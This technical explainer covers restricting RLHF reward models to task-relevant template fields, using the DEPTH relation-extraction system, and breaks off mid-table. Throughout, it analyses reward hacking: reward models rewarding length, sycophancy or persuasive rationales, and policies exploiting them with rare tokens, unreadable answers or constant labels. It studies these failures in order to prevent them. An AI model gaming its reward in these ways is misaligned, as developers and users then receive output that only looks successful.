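# Restricting Reward Models to the Task-Relevant Parts of Prompts and Responses

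## Reward models, pairwise preferences and irrelevant text

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses, and developers use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. It learns from pairwise preferences, which are pairs of responses to the same prompt where a person or another language model preferred one and rejected the other. The preferred response usually differs from the rejected one in several ways. It may be longer, better formatted or more agreeable as well as more correct, and the reward model can learn to reward any of these differences.

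One remedy is to limit the reward model's input. A template fixed before training splits every prompt and response into a scored part and an unscored part. The scored part holds the fields that determine whether the response accomplishes the task, and the unscored part holds everything else, such as worked examples, rationales and formatting. The reward model trains only on the scored part. The clearest published case is DEPTH, a system that extracts relations between terms in a sentence. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* and call the splitting step "causal factorization".

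### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reward models of this kind are part of a training procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces RLHF's standard three-step form to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. A base language model only continues text, so developers train it to imitate example responses until it reliably answers questions. About 10,000 examples were enough at the time of InstructGPT.

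In the second step, developers train the reward model. OpenAI used comparisons on 33,000 prompts for this. Developers usually start from the fine-tuned language model and add a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number, the score. Because that state is computed from the whole prompt and response, any of the text can affect the score.

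The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model in training, now called the policy, writes responses to another set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores the responses, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable.

The classic algorithm for this step is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). For each token in a sampled response, PPO estimates an advantage A, which is how much better the result was than a second network predicted. It then computes the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the slightly older policy that generated the response. PPO maximizes the smaller of ρA and the same product with ρ clipped to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, the objective stops increasing once the token is 20% more probable, which limits how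 much a single batch of responses can change the policy.

Many small changes can still add up to a large one, and RLHF therefore also includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy maximizes

r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model),

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In practice developers estimate the divergence from the responses that the policy writes, by subtracting the starting model's log-probability for a response from the policy's. Yang and colleagues began with β = 0.01. At that setting, a response whose log-probability has risen by 10 loses 0.1 of reward.

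By 2026 RLHF had become one of several training stages. Lambert describes recipes in which much of the reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a mathematics or coding problem instead of a learned preference model scoring it. Preference-based reward models are still used for qualities that no program can check. The recipe for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, ends with a stage that combines both kinds of reward.

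### The pairwise loss

To turn comparisons into scores, developers assume a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻ depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives one half, and a large positive gap gives nearly one. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimizing the pairwise loss

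L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

averaged over all pairs.

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the sigmoid of 0.8 is about 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. Swapping the scores would raise the loss to 1.17, and equal scores would give 0.69. If the scores were 101.2 and 100.4, the loss would still be 0.37, because it depends only on the gap. A reward model's score therefore has no meaning on its own, and a response that scores 100 may be bad.

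Anything the two responses have in common therefore also cancels out, and the model can use any difference between them to predict which one is preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make this explicit for a linear reward model, whose score is a weighted sum of features. Fitting this model is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences in features between the preferred and rejected responses. The features can include correctness, if the network can represent it, and length, which is much easier to compute.

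Suppose that in the pair above, the whole gap of 0.8 comes from correctness, and the preferred response is also 80 words longer. If the reward model adds 2.5 points for every hundred words, the gap grows from 0.8 to 2.8 and the loss on this pair falls from 0.37 to 0.06, even though the model has learned nothing more about the task. If length differed at random between preferred and rejected responses, its effect would average out over many pairs. But if preferred responses tend to be longer across the dataset, training pushes the weight on length upward, because the loss formula doesn't distinguish the reasons for a preference from features that merely accompany it.

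Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels out when their rewards are compared. Irrelevant text in the prompt can therefore lower the loss only by changing the difference between the two rewards, for instance if a worked example in the prompt shares wording with one of the responses.

### Spurious reward and counterfactual invariance

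Spurious reward is reward that a response gains or loses through features irrelevant to task success. Common examples are length, formatting and sycophantic agreement with the user, which *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists among the attributes that reward models wrongly associate with high reward. Researchers have tested how strongly reward models respond to such features by altering the features directly.

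A sound reward model should be counterfactually invariant, meaning that its score stays the same when only an irrelevant feature of the text changes. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally. Let Z be the irrelevant feature, and let T(z) be the prompt and response as they would have been had Z taken the value z. A reward model r is counterfactually invariant to Z if r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′.

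Their own experiment on sycophancy shows what a violation would look like. They took questions in which the user proposes an answer but admits to being unsure, and they planted a false cue in the preference data. The preferred response opened with "Yes, you are right." in 80% of pairs, and the rejected response did in the other 20%. A reward model that scored responses only on this phrase would have a pairwise accuracy of 80%. Giving the phrase a bonus of about 1.4 points would lower the model's average loss from 0.69, the value for guessing, to 0.50. One can test for the cue by deleting the phrase from a response and scoring it again, since any change in the score is spurious reward.

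Length is harder to test this way. Wang and colleagues point out that, given a 100-word response, it is difficult to produce the 50-word response that would have existed in its place, because cutting words tends to cut content too.

More data of the same kind would not remove the planted cue, because the phrase would still predict the preference four times out of five. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) makes the general point that a limited set of preferences is compatible with incorrect reward functions as well as the true one. Pairs in which the cue does not accompany the better answer would help distinguish the true function from the incorrect ones, but ordinary preference data may contain few such pairs.

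The definition of invariance also requires people to decide which features are irrelevant. Wang and colleagues concede in a footnote that "true" causality means what the user believes to be true. For a general chatbot, the choice of irrelevant features is contestable. Lambert argues that style and format are a large part of what RLHF teaches and affect how well readers understand an answer, so a reward model that ignored layout entirely would miss something users want. The case for calling a feature irrelevant is much stronger when the task has a short answer that is either right or wrong.

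A reward model learning a false cue is a different problem from a policy exploiting that cue. A researcher can detect the false cue from the model's scores on a fixed set of texts before any reinforcement learning, while the exploitation results from training a policy on those scores. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for both problems, which causes some confusion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reserves it for a policy that finds responses that score highly but fail the intended objective. Yang and colleagues apply it to a reward model that gives high scores because of spurious correlations.

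Either problem can occur without the other. A reward model can favor long responses without doing harm if the policy can only output a single word. A policy can also find errors that don't correspond to any pattern in the preference data. In Lambert's example, a policy repeats rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model's training raises their score. *From Approximation to Emergence* attributes such failures to a shift in distribution. The optimized policy produces different responses from those in the comparisons, so the reward model has to extrapolate to lengths and formats that were rare in its data. High accuracy on held-out pairs from the same distribution as the training data is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to optimize against.

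False cues that are easy to produce are the natural concern. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), optimization tends to settle on features that an evaluator readily rewards and that a policy can easily produce more of. Length fits this description well. The drift penalty limits how far the policy can move toward such features, but it applies equally to useful changes.

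### Relation extraction

DEPTH addresses relation extraction, a task with short, checkable answers. A system receives a sentence and two entities mentioned in it and must choose the relation between them from a closed list. Yang and colleagues take many of their examples from SciERC, a dataset of abstracts from computer science papers. Its list has eight labels: USED-FOR, FEATURE-OF, HYPONYM-OF (one thing is a type of another), PART-OF, EVALUATE-FOR, COMPARE, CONJUNCTION and NO-RELATION. The last is correct when the sentence supports none of the others.

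The model gives its answer in a fixed field of JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, as in `{"relationship": "USED-FOR"}`, and may add a rationale. In one of the paper's cases, the entities are a family of grammars and the task of semantic interpretation, and the model writes several sentences of grammatical analysis after the label USED-FOR. Whether the answer is correct depends only on the label.

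Language models do badly at choosing NO-RELATION. To measure this, Yang and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of unrelated entity pairs to which the model assigns some relation:

hallucination rate = FN / (TP + FN),

where TP counts the unrelated pairs that the model labels NO-RELATION and FN counts the unrelated pairs that it labels as anything else. When they gave the SciERC task to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters, without any worked examples or further training, it assigned a relation to 1,430 of 1,475 unrelated pairs. That is a hallucination rate of 96.9%.

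On the 980 related pairs alone, with NO-RELATION removed from the list of labels, the model produced 361 correct relations and 576 false ones. With the unrelated pairs included, it produced 377 correct relations and 1,955 false ones. Precision, the share of asserted relations that were correct, fell from 38.5% to 16.2%. The label EVALUATE-FOR accounted for 851 of the false relations.

The figure of 1,475 does not match the paper's dataset statistics, which list 4,088 pairs in the SciERC test set, roughly 3,690 of them unrelated. The rate seems reliable, since the main results give 97.0% for the same model and prompt. SciERC is not the only hard case, since this model's rate averaged 80.7% across eight datasets. A system could reach a rate of zero by answering NO-RELATION every time, so the rate means little without a measure of how many real relations the system finds.

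Newer models still make this kind of error. Ming, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR-RE*, tested GPT-5 mini on SemRepGS, a set of biomedical sentences in which 68% of candidate pairs are unrelated. With direct prompting, the model found 84% of the true relations, but only 53% of the relations it predicted were correct. They note that false relations matter most when the output feeds a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, because the errors carry over into later analyses.

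Yang and colleagues used RLHF to train the tendency out of Qwen, but their preference pairs contain irrelevant text that the pairwise loss can reward. In each pair, the preferred response has the true label and a rationale for it, and the rejected response has a wrong label and a plausible explanation of why someone might choose it. A language model wrote both explanations. Because the responses differ in several sentences of argument as well as a short label, a reward model given the full responses could lower its loss by distinguishing natural rationales from strained ones, without comparing the label to the sentence being labeled. A policy trained on those scores could then gain reward by writing more convincing rationales for the same wrong labels.

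## How the fixed-template method works

DEPTH removes these rationales from the text before passing it to the reward model. Yang and colleagues wrote one template for prompts and one for responses, and they use these templates both to train the reward model on preference pairs and, later, to score the policy's responses.

One of the paper's example sentences illustrates the whole process. It introduces a new methodology for making a term aggregation system more accurate, then describes the texts that the system relies on. The two entities are "methodology" and "accuracy". Suppose the correct label is USED-FOR.

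### Splitting the prompt

DEPTH begins by shortening the sentence. The open-source parser spaCy produces a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. DEPTH then finds the shortest path through the tree between the two entities. In this example, the path runs from "methodology" through "improve" to "accuracy". A language model rewrites the sentence around that path, which gives "This paper proposes a new methodology to improve accuracy." If the path is uninformative, the model is instructed to return the original sentence. The model also turns the path into a short description in ordinary English.

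The shortened sentence and the description then go into a much longer prompt that the policy answers. This prompt contains everything that might help a language model choose a label, including ten worked examples drawn at random from the training set. The template divides the prompt, x, into a scored part x₁ and an unscored part x₂, and likewise divides the response, y, into y₁ and y₂.

| Text | Contents for the example sentence | Part |
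|---|---|---|
| Task definition | A short instruction to determine the relation between two entities | x₁ |
| Sentence | The shortened sentence | x₁ |
| Entity pair | "methodology" and "accuracy" | x₁ |
| Dependency description | An account of how "improve" connects the two entities | x₁ |
| List of labels | The eight SciERC labels | x₁ |
| Relation definitions | What each label means | x₂ |
| Guidelines | For example, to answer NO-RELATION if no relation is clearly indicated | x₂ |
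| Worked examples | Ten other sentences with their correct labels | x₂ |
| Label | `{"relationship": "USED-FOR"}` | y₁ |
| Everything else in the response | A rationale, extra formatting | y₂ |

The reward model receives only x₁ and y₁. For the example sentence, that input is a short form filled in with the sentence, entities, description and list of labels, followed by one answer in JSON.

Leaving the relation definitions unscored is a less obvious choice than leaving out the worked examples. The policy sees definitions and guidelines that specify what FEATURE-OF means and which way a one-directional relation runs, and a person grading the answer would want to know both. The reward model has to learn them from its training pairs. This is feasible because each dataset has a fixed list of labels and thousands of examples, but the reward model would have little basis for scoring a label it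 had never seen. Label names therefore matter, and Yang and colleagues mapped 13 of NYT11's labels to their Re-TACRED equivalents before training one model on both of these news datasets.

The scored part also contains generated text, since a language model writes both the shortened sentence and the dependency description. If the shortening removes the words that express a relation, the reward model can't recover them. However, both responses in a preference pair share these fields, so an awkward phrase there doesn't directly favor either response.

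### Making pairs from gold labels

Relation extraction datasets include a correct label for each entity pair, called the gold label. Yang and colleagues turn each gold label into several preference pairs, one for each wrong label. SciERC has eight labels, so the example sentence yields seven pairs. The preferred response always has the label USED-FOR, while the rejected response has a different wrong label in each pair, such as FEATURE-OF, HYPONYM-OF or NO-RELATION. Nobody compares responses by hand, so the only human judgments are the annotations in the original dataset.

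Each response also comes with a generated rationale, which the template discards before training. A developer who intended to train only a restricted reward model could skip generating the rationales.

The procedure produces many preference pairs. SciERC's training and development sets together contain 18,905 entity pairs, which would give 132,335 preference pairs. TACRED, a larger news dataset with 42 labels, has 90,755 entity pairs and would give about 3.7 million preference pairs.

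It also carries the dataset's imbalance over to the preference pairs. NO-RELATION is the preferred label in about 90% of SciERC's preference pairs and the rejected label in only 1.4%. A reward model that ignored the sentence, always ranked NO-RELATION first and guessed among the other seven labels would still have a pairwise accuracy of about 94%. The template can't remove this shortcut, because the label is in the scored part.

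### The restricted loss

DEPTH keeps the ordinary pairwise loss but replaces the full prompt and responses with their scored parts:

L = −log σ(r(x₁, y₁⁺) − r(x₁, y₁⁻)).

The rest of the loss stays the same, and the method adds no layers to the reward model. But the two inputs in a comparison now differ only in the label.

Suppose that for the example sentence the reward model gives USED-FOR a score of 1.5, NO-RELATION 0.3 and PART-OF −0.9. The gap between USED-FOR and NO-RELATION is 1.2, which gives a loss of 0.26. The gap between USED-FOR and PART-OF is 2.4, which gives a loss of 0.09. Training therefore adjusts the reward model more in response to the first comparison, where the scores are closer.

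Because every wrong label appears in a pair, one can work out which scores the training aims for. Take a group of examples that the reward model can't tell apart, and let pₐ and p_b be the shares of them with gold labels a and b. Whenever the data compare these two labels, a wins with frequency pₐ / (pₐ + p_b). The average loss is lowest when the sigmoid of the score gap equals this frequency, which happens when

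r(a) − r(b) = log(pₐ / p_b).

This equation holds for all 28 pairs of labels if each label's score is the logarithm of its probability plus any constant. A perfectly trained restricted reward model is therefore equivalent to a relation classifier. If USED-FOR is correct for 60% of such examples and NO-RELATION for 30%, their scores should differ by log 2, or about 0.69.

DEPTH might not need a learned reward model. The policy trains on the same dataset as the reward model, so the gold label is available for every prompt, and a program could check whether the policy's label matches it. *R1-RE* (Dai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) does this for relation extraction. A learned reward model does give a plausible wrong label more credit than an absurd one, and it can score sentences that nobody has annotated. But it can also rank the gold label below a wrong one, which a direct comparison never does.

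### Scoring the policy

During reinforcement learning, the policy still receives the full prompt, with the definitions, guidelines and worked examples, and writes a full response. For the example sentence, it might answer `{"relationship": "NO-RELATION"}` and add two persuasive sentences about why the methodology and the accuracy are unconnected. The template extracts the label, places it after x₁, and passes the result to the reward model, which returns 0.3. A less persuasive argument for the same label would get the same score. Because there are eight labels, responses with a valid label can receive only eight different scores on this prompt.

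Giving the reward model less of the prompt than the policy receives is useful when the prompt is misleading. Yang and colleagues describe a prompt whose worked example leads a language model to associate the terms "POS tagging" and "named entity recognition" with the label COMPARE. The model then answers COMPARE for a new sentence that contains both terms, although the correct answer is NO-RELATION. A reward model that also received the worked example might make the same association and reward the mistake. The restricted reward model never receives the example, so it can give COMPARE a low score, and PPO can then train the policy not to copy the label from the example. The reward model could still have learned the association from its own training pairs if the two terms often appear there with that label.

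PPO next turns the score into an advantage for each token by subtracting what the second network, the critic, predicted at that point. Suppose the policy currently chooses USED-FOR and NO-RELATION equally often for the example sentence. Ignoring the drift penalty and reward rescaling, the critic should predict 0.9, the average of 1.5 and 0.3, before the policy writes the label. The label's advantage is then +0.6 if the policy writes USED-FOR, which PPO makes more probable, and −0.6 if it writes NO-RELATION.

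Training can still change the unscored text. If the policy reasons before giving a label, the reasoning tokens also receive credit for a good label or blame for a bad one. A rationale after the label receives much less of either, because by then a good critic can predict the score almost exactly, so the advantage is near zero. In both cases, the drift penalty applies to the whole response.

DEPTH's prompt probably produces little such text, since the answer in the worked example that Yang and colleagues print is only the JSON label. An unrestricted reward model would therefore learn from responses with rationales but score many responses without them. The template gives the restricted model inputs of the same form during training and scoring.

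### Software, limits and training time

The method needs very little new code. Yang and colleagues used version 0.8.5 of OpenRLHF, an open-source RLHF library, and changed only the text that reaches the reward model. They started both the reward model and the policy from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Their PPO learning rates and drift penalty match those in OpenRLHF's current example command, so the reinforcement learning itself was fairly standard. The library's current version accepts a custom reward function that receives the full prompt and response, which would be a natural place to apply a template.

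The reward model's input can be at most 1,024 tokens long, while the policy's prompt can be up to 4,096. The paper's worked example is nearly 90 words long, and many of those words are technical terms or labels that take several tokens each. Ten such examples, plus the definitions and guidelines, would probably not fit within 1,024 tokens. An unrestricted reward model with the same limit might therefore lose part of its prompt, which matters when comparing it with a restricted one.

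Training ran on a single machine with eight Nvidia H20 GPUs. Across eight datasets, training took an average of 3.6 hours for the reward model and 4.5 days for the policy. The policy takes much longer because it must generate a new response for each prompt before PPO can train on it.

The training times for each dataset suggest that the reward models did not train on every possible pair. TACRED would produce 28 times as many preference pairs as SciERC, but its reward model took only 1.8 times as long to train (4.7 hours versus 2.6), even though both runs were supposed to be a single pass over the data. Yang and colleagues probably sampled TACRED's pairs, but they don't describe doing so. They also don't say whether PPO used each prompt once or once for every preference pair built from it. Anyone reproducing the method would have to decide both, and the sampling rule could change how often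 NO-RELATION is the preferred label.

### Responses without a readable label

The most important omission is that Yang and colleagues do not state what reward a response earns during PPO if the template can't extract a label from it. This can happen because the JSON is malformed, the response contains two different labels or one that isn't on the list, or the policy reaches its limit of 1,024 tokens before giving an answer. When DEPTH is in use after training, it can mark a missing label as "Fail". It then uses a second prompt to have the model review all of the labels for a sentence together and supply the missing one.

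Giving unreadable answers a default reward of zero could backfire, because only the differences between scores have meaning and zero isn't a neutral score. If the eight labels on some prompt scored between −4 and −1, an unreadable answer would earn the highest reward, and PPO would train the policy to produce more unreadable answers. Sending the reward model an empty answer field would be no safer, because every answer in its training data contained a label, so its score for an empty field would be unpredictable.

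Keeping the scores near zero is one way to make a fixed penalty more reliable. *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) does this for a reward model that scores tool calls, the structured commands a language model uses to operate other software. Its pairwise loss includes a term proportional to (r⁺ + r⁻)², which penalizes the reward model if the two scores in a pair don't roughly balance around zero. DEPTH's loss has no such term. Its PPO settings do normalize rewards, but the effect on unreadable answers would depend on the value they received before normalization.

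Descriptions of systems that compute rewards with a program usually include the rule. The program that Dai and colleagues use reads only the last answer field in the response and gives −3 if that field doesn't contain a valid label. A valid label earns 1 point for its format, then gains 2 if it is correct or loses 1.5 if it is wrong, for a total of 3 or −0.5. The policy therefore always scores higher by guessing a label than by leaving the field unusable.

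Rules for tool calls vary more. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) gives zero to output that doesn't parse and 0.2 points to a single call that parses but names the wrong tool. *MATCH* (2026) assigns a fixed penalty if a required call is missing. *Tool-R0* (2026) uses a lenient parser to avoid unnecessary failures, accepting JSON inside a code block or with Python-style quotation marks. Adding a lenient parser to DEPTH would also be sensible, since a misplaced quotation mark doesn't affect whether the relation is correct.

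Many of these systems also give a small reward for following the format. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) weights this reward at 0.1, against 0.9 for a correct answer. The weight has to be small because a large format reward brings back the problem that the template removes. *MORE-R1* (2026), which extracts relations from text and images, gives one point each for a correct label, for following a six-step reasoning format, and for exceeding a set length. A long, well-formatted response with the wrong label therefore earns two points, the same as a short, well-formatted response with the right label. Sample code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds 0.2 points if a response to a mathematics problem contains the word "Step" or "Therefore".

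A format check can do more than keep outputs readable. *Relation Reasoning with LLMs in Expensive Optimization* (2026) trains a model to output many labels at once in JSON, and counts their accuracy only if the JSON is valid and has the right number of labels. It also reduces the reward if one label dominates the output, to discourage repeating a single answer. A policy trained on SciERC could similarly learn to answer NO-RELATION every time.

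### Which tasks a template can split

A fixed template suits a task if a program can locate the part of the response that determines success and the text left for scoring is enough to judge that part. Classification easily meets both conditions. The answer is a label from a closed list, so a developer can generate every possible wrong answer, as Yang and colleagues do.

Tool calls also work well with this method, because software can execute them only if they have a strict structure. *ToolRL* (2025) compares the tool name, parameter names and parameter values with those in a reference call. *MATCH* checks the parameters only if the tool name is correct, since otherwise a policy could earn partial credit for giving good parameters to the wrong tool.

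The closest counterpart to DEPTH's learned reward model is the one that Agarwal and colleagues trained for tool calls. It receives the specifications of the available functions, the conversation so far and the generated call, but no rationale for the call. There are too many possible wrong calls to list, so they collected real mistakes from 11 language models by comparing the models' calls with the correct ones, and kept one mistake per request. This yielded 180,000 training examples. They also replaced the names of functions and parameters with random strings, so the names give no hint of what a function does and the reward model needs the specification to judge the call. DEPTH can leave its relation definitions unscored only because its labels stay the same across examples.

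The method suits short answers to questions if the response marks where the answer begins and ends. The code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* looks first for a boxed answer and then for a line that starts with "Final answer" or "Answer". Without such a marker, it can be hard to tell which words belong to the answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives an example in which a reward model scored answers to a question about the capital of Italy, and "Rome" scored highest. Adding "GA", which changes the city to one in the US state of Georgia, lowered the score, as it should. But adding that Rome is also known as the Eternal City, which is true, also lowered the score somewhat. A template that kept only the first word would miss the error in "Rome, GA", but if it kept the whole line, the reward model could still penalize harmless additions.

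Essays, advice and dialogue don't have a field that a template could extract. The quality of an essay depends on its argument, evidence and wording throughout. In medical advice, a warning in the last sentence may determine whether the response is safe. A reply in a conversation may be good or bad because of something the user mentioned much earlier, so a template can't safely discard parts of the prompt either. Developers could define a field for these tasks, such as a one-line recommendation at the end of a page of advice, but the reward model would then ignore most of what the user reads.

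Some tasks combine both kinds of output. *SLCA-GRPO* (2026) trains a model that calls tools and then writes a summary for the user. It scores the tool calls field by field and uses a preference score for the summary. This keeps irrelevant text from affecting the tool-call reward, but the summary's reward can still depend on length or tone.

Even for a single task, which parts of a response are relevant depends on what the developer wants from it. The rationale is irrelevant to DEPTH because DEPTH's output goes into a database of relations. *The Answer Lies Within* (2025) also concerns relation extraction, but it aims to produce explanations that people can use, so dropping them would remove part of the intended output. Its training computes an advantage for each explanation together with its label.

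In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) reverse DEPTH's split. They train one model to write reasoning that a second model uses to produce an answer. Their reward model receives the problem and the reasoning but not the final answer, so it can't give flawed reasoning a high score just because the answer is right. The overall reward checks the answer separately, and it counts the reasoning score only to the extent that the reasoning changes the second model's success rate.

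## Theory: what the restriction removes and what it assumes

Yang and colleagues justify their template with a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first helps determine the second. They divide the content of a prompt and response into relevant factors, s, and irrelevant factors such as length and style, s̄. In ordinary reward model training, both have an arrow to the reward r:

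s → r ← s̄

Yang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to the arrow from s̄ to r. DEPTH removes this arrow by hiding from the reward model the text that carries s̄. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* starts from the same two arrows, but its method trains a network to separate the factors.

### Invariance by construction

A restricted reward model computes its score from the scored part alone, so r(x, y) = g(x₁, y₁) for some function g. Editing only x₂ or y₂ doesn't change the inputs to g, so the score stays the same. This requires no assumptions about the data or the training, so it holds even for a network with random weights and for texts unlike anything in the preference data. The guarantee for unfamiliar texts matters most in reinforcement learning, because the policy tends to drift toward unusual text.

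Wang and colleagues take their definition of counterfactual invariance from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), which also proves that a predictor is invariant to a feature Z exactly when it depends only on the part of the text that Z does not affect. A template is a developer's guess at that part, and Z can affect the scored fields too. An irrelevant aside in the original sentence may change how the language model shortens it, which changes x₁. A policy that reasons before answering may reach a different label after a different rationale, and the score then changes because the answer changed, which is what the developer wants. The guarantee therefore covers only changes to the unscored text that leave the scored text fixed.

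The restriction also doesn't correct the preferences. Wang and colleagues' diagram has an arrow from the irrelevant feature to the human preference, since people may choose a response because it is longer. Suppose raters often choose a wrong label because its rationale is more confident. A restricted reward model trained on their choices never receives the rationale, but it still learns to score that label too highly. DEPTH avoids this problem because its preferences come from gold labels, which annotators assigned before any rationale existed.

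Ordinary preference data may not show whether such an arrow exists. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a signal, which measures how well a response meets the needs of the prompt, from artifacts, which depend only on the responses. If the signal and an artifact always rise and fall together, a model that rewards only the signal and a model that also rewards the artifact can predict the same preferences, and no amount of data from that source would distinguish them. A template resolves the ambiguity by adding a person's judgment about which fields matter.

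### Learning the relevant part from data

Without a template, a method has to find the relevant part statistically. Under Wang and colleagues' diagram, an invariant reward model's scores have the same distribution for every value of Z, so they add a penalty to the pairwise loss for any difference between these distributions, measured by maximum mean discrepancy. For length, they sort responses into bins and compare every pair of bins.

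Equal distributions are necessary for invariance but don't guarantee it. Suppose a reward model gives +1 to long answers and −1 to short ones on science questions, and does the reverse on history questions. If the two subjects are equally common and have the same mix of lengths, long and short answers each score +1 half the time and −1 the other half. The penalty is zero, yet switching any answer between long and short changes its score by two points. The penalty also applies only to the distribution of texts used in training, and a policy can move away from that distribution.

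The right condition depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Veitch and colleagues give the example of MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs whose annotators wrote sentences to fit an assigned label. Annotators often used words like "not" when writing contradictions, so negation became a false cue for that label. In such data, an invariant predictor's scores should be independent of the cue among examples with the same label, but not necessarily overall.

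Using the wrong condition can harm the model. On clothing reviews with a planted cue, Veitch and colleagues found that the matching penalty reduced the share of predictions that flipped with the cue to 1.4%. With the mismatched penalty, the share never fell below 2.8%, and very strong versions of that penalty badly reduced accuracy. On reviews without a planted cue, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to irrelevant changes.

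DEPTH's rationales resemble the MNLI sentences because a language model wrote each rationale to fit an assigned label. A developer who wanted to keep the rationales and add a penalty should therefore compare preferred responses with each other and rejected responses with each other. The "conditional" version that Wang and colleagues tested does this, and it removed their planted phrase more effectively than the version with a single overall penalty.

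*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover the relevant factors themselves. It assumes that hidden variables, some relevant and some irrelevant, generate the text. Its first theorem shows that if the developer can measure the irrelevant feature, such as length, the relevant variables can be recovered up to a transformation that loses no information. This requires that the text determine the hidden variables, and that the probability of any event involving the irrelevant ones change with the measured feature. Two values of the feature are enough. But a variable counts as relevant only if it is statistically independent of the feature, so the method would lose a real quality that tends to accompany length.

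Their second theorem relies on differences between human labelers instead of a measured feature. If one labeler's judgments depend on hidden variables 1 to 4 and another's on 3 to 5, the theorem shows that the overlap, variables 3 and 4, can be recovered. It assumes that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of these variables and that the weights vary enough between labelers. The overlap equals the relevant set only if every labeler uses all the relevant variables and no irrelevant variable influences every labeler. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that such an irrelevant variable would be indistinguishable from a relevant one. DEPTH's pairs lack differences between labelers because a single procedure determines every preference.

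The theorems describe what unlimited data would allow. In a simulation with known hidden variables, the method of Ng and colleagues recovered the relevant ones with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. Learned methods can in principle separate factors expressed in the same words, such as a claim and its tone, whereas templates can only separate whole fields.

### What each loss rewards

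The causal diagram shows which text can affect the score, but not how much or in which direction. We can calculate both for pairs built the way DEPTH builds them.

For a reward model that scores only the label, the previous section's equation for score gaps implies that the best score is

r(x, a) = log p(a | x) + c(x),

where p(a | x) is the share of examples with gold label a among those that the model can't tell apart from x, and c(x) is the same for every label. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, prove a general version of this result. Training a model to rank the true label above even one randomly drawn wrong label recovers the correct probabilities, given enough data and a model able to represent them.

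The analysis also shows why the way wrong labels are drawn matters. If they come from a distribution n(a), the raw score becomes log p(a | x) − log n(a), plus a constant. DEPTH pairs each gold label with every wrong label once, so log n(a) is the same for all labels and cancels out when they are compared. Suppose instead that a developer tried to offset the dataset's imbalance by making NO-RELATION four times as likely as USED-FOR to be drawn as the wrong label. On a sentence where NO-RELATION has probability 0.6 and USED-FOR 0.3, NO-RELATION should lead by log 2, or 0.69. The uneven draw subtracts log 4, or 1.39, from that lead, so USED-FOR leads by 0.69.

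Now let the reward model score a rationale e along with the label. Write q_right(e | x, a) for the probability that the generator writes e when a is the gold label, and q_wrong(e | x, a) for the probability that it writes e when a is a wrong label. The calculation needs four assumptions:

- Every wrong label is equally likely to appear in a pair.
- The generator writes the two rationales separately, and its defense of a wrong label doesn't depend on which label is correct.
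- Any rationale that can accompany a right answer can also accompany a wrong one, and vice versa.
- The data are unlimited, and the reward model can represent the best possible scores.

Take two responses, label a with rationale e and label b with rationale f. The first is preferred with a frequency proportional to

p(a | x) · q_right(e | x, a) · q_wrong(f | x, b),

and the second with a frequency proportional to

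p(b | x) · q_right(f | x, b) · q_wrong(e | x, a).

The loss is lowest when the score gap equals the logarithm of the ratio between these frequencies. Collecting the terms for each response gives

r(x, a, e) = log p(a | x) + log [q_right(e | x, a) / q_wrong(e | x, a)] + c(x).

The middle term is the spurious reward. It is zero if rationales for right and wrong answers look alike, and positive if the rationale e is more typical of right answers. The second assumption is the most doubtful, because a generator that knows the correct label may defend a wrong one by contrasting it with the correct one. If so, no single score per response can reproduce all the frequencies, and training fits them only approximately.

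Suppose labels A and B have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 for some sentence. Rationales for right answers quote the sentence 80% of the time, and rationales for wrong answers quote it 40% of the time. Quoting the sentence adds log(0.8/0.4), or 0.69, to the score, and not quoting it adds log(0.2/0.6), or −1.10. With c(x) set to zero, the scores are as follows.

| Response | Label term | Rationale term | Score |
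|---|---|---|---|
| A with a quotation | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
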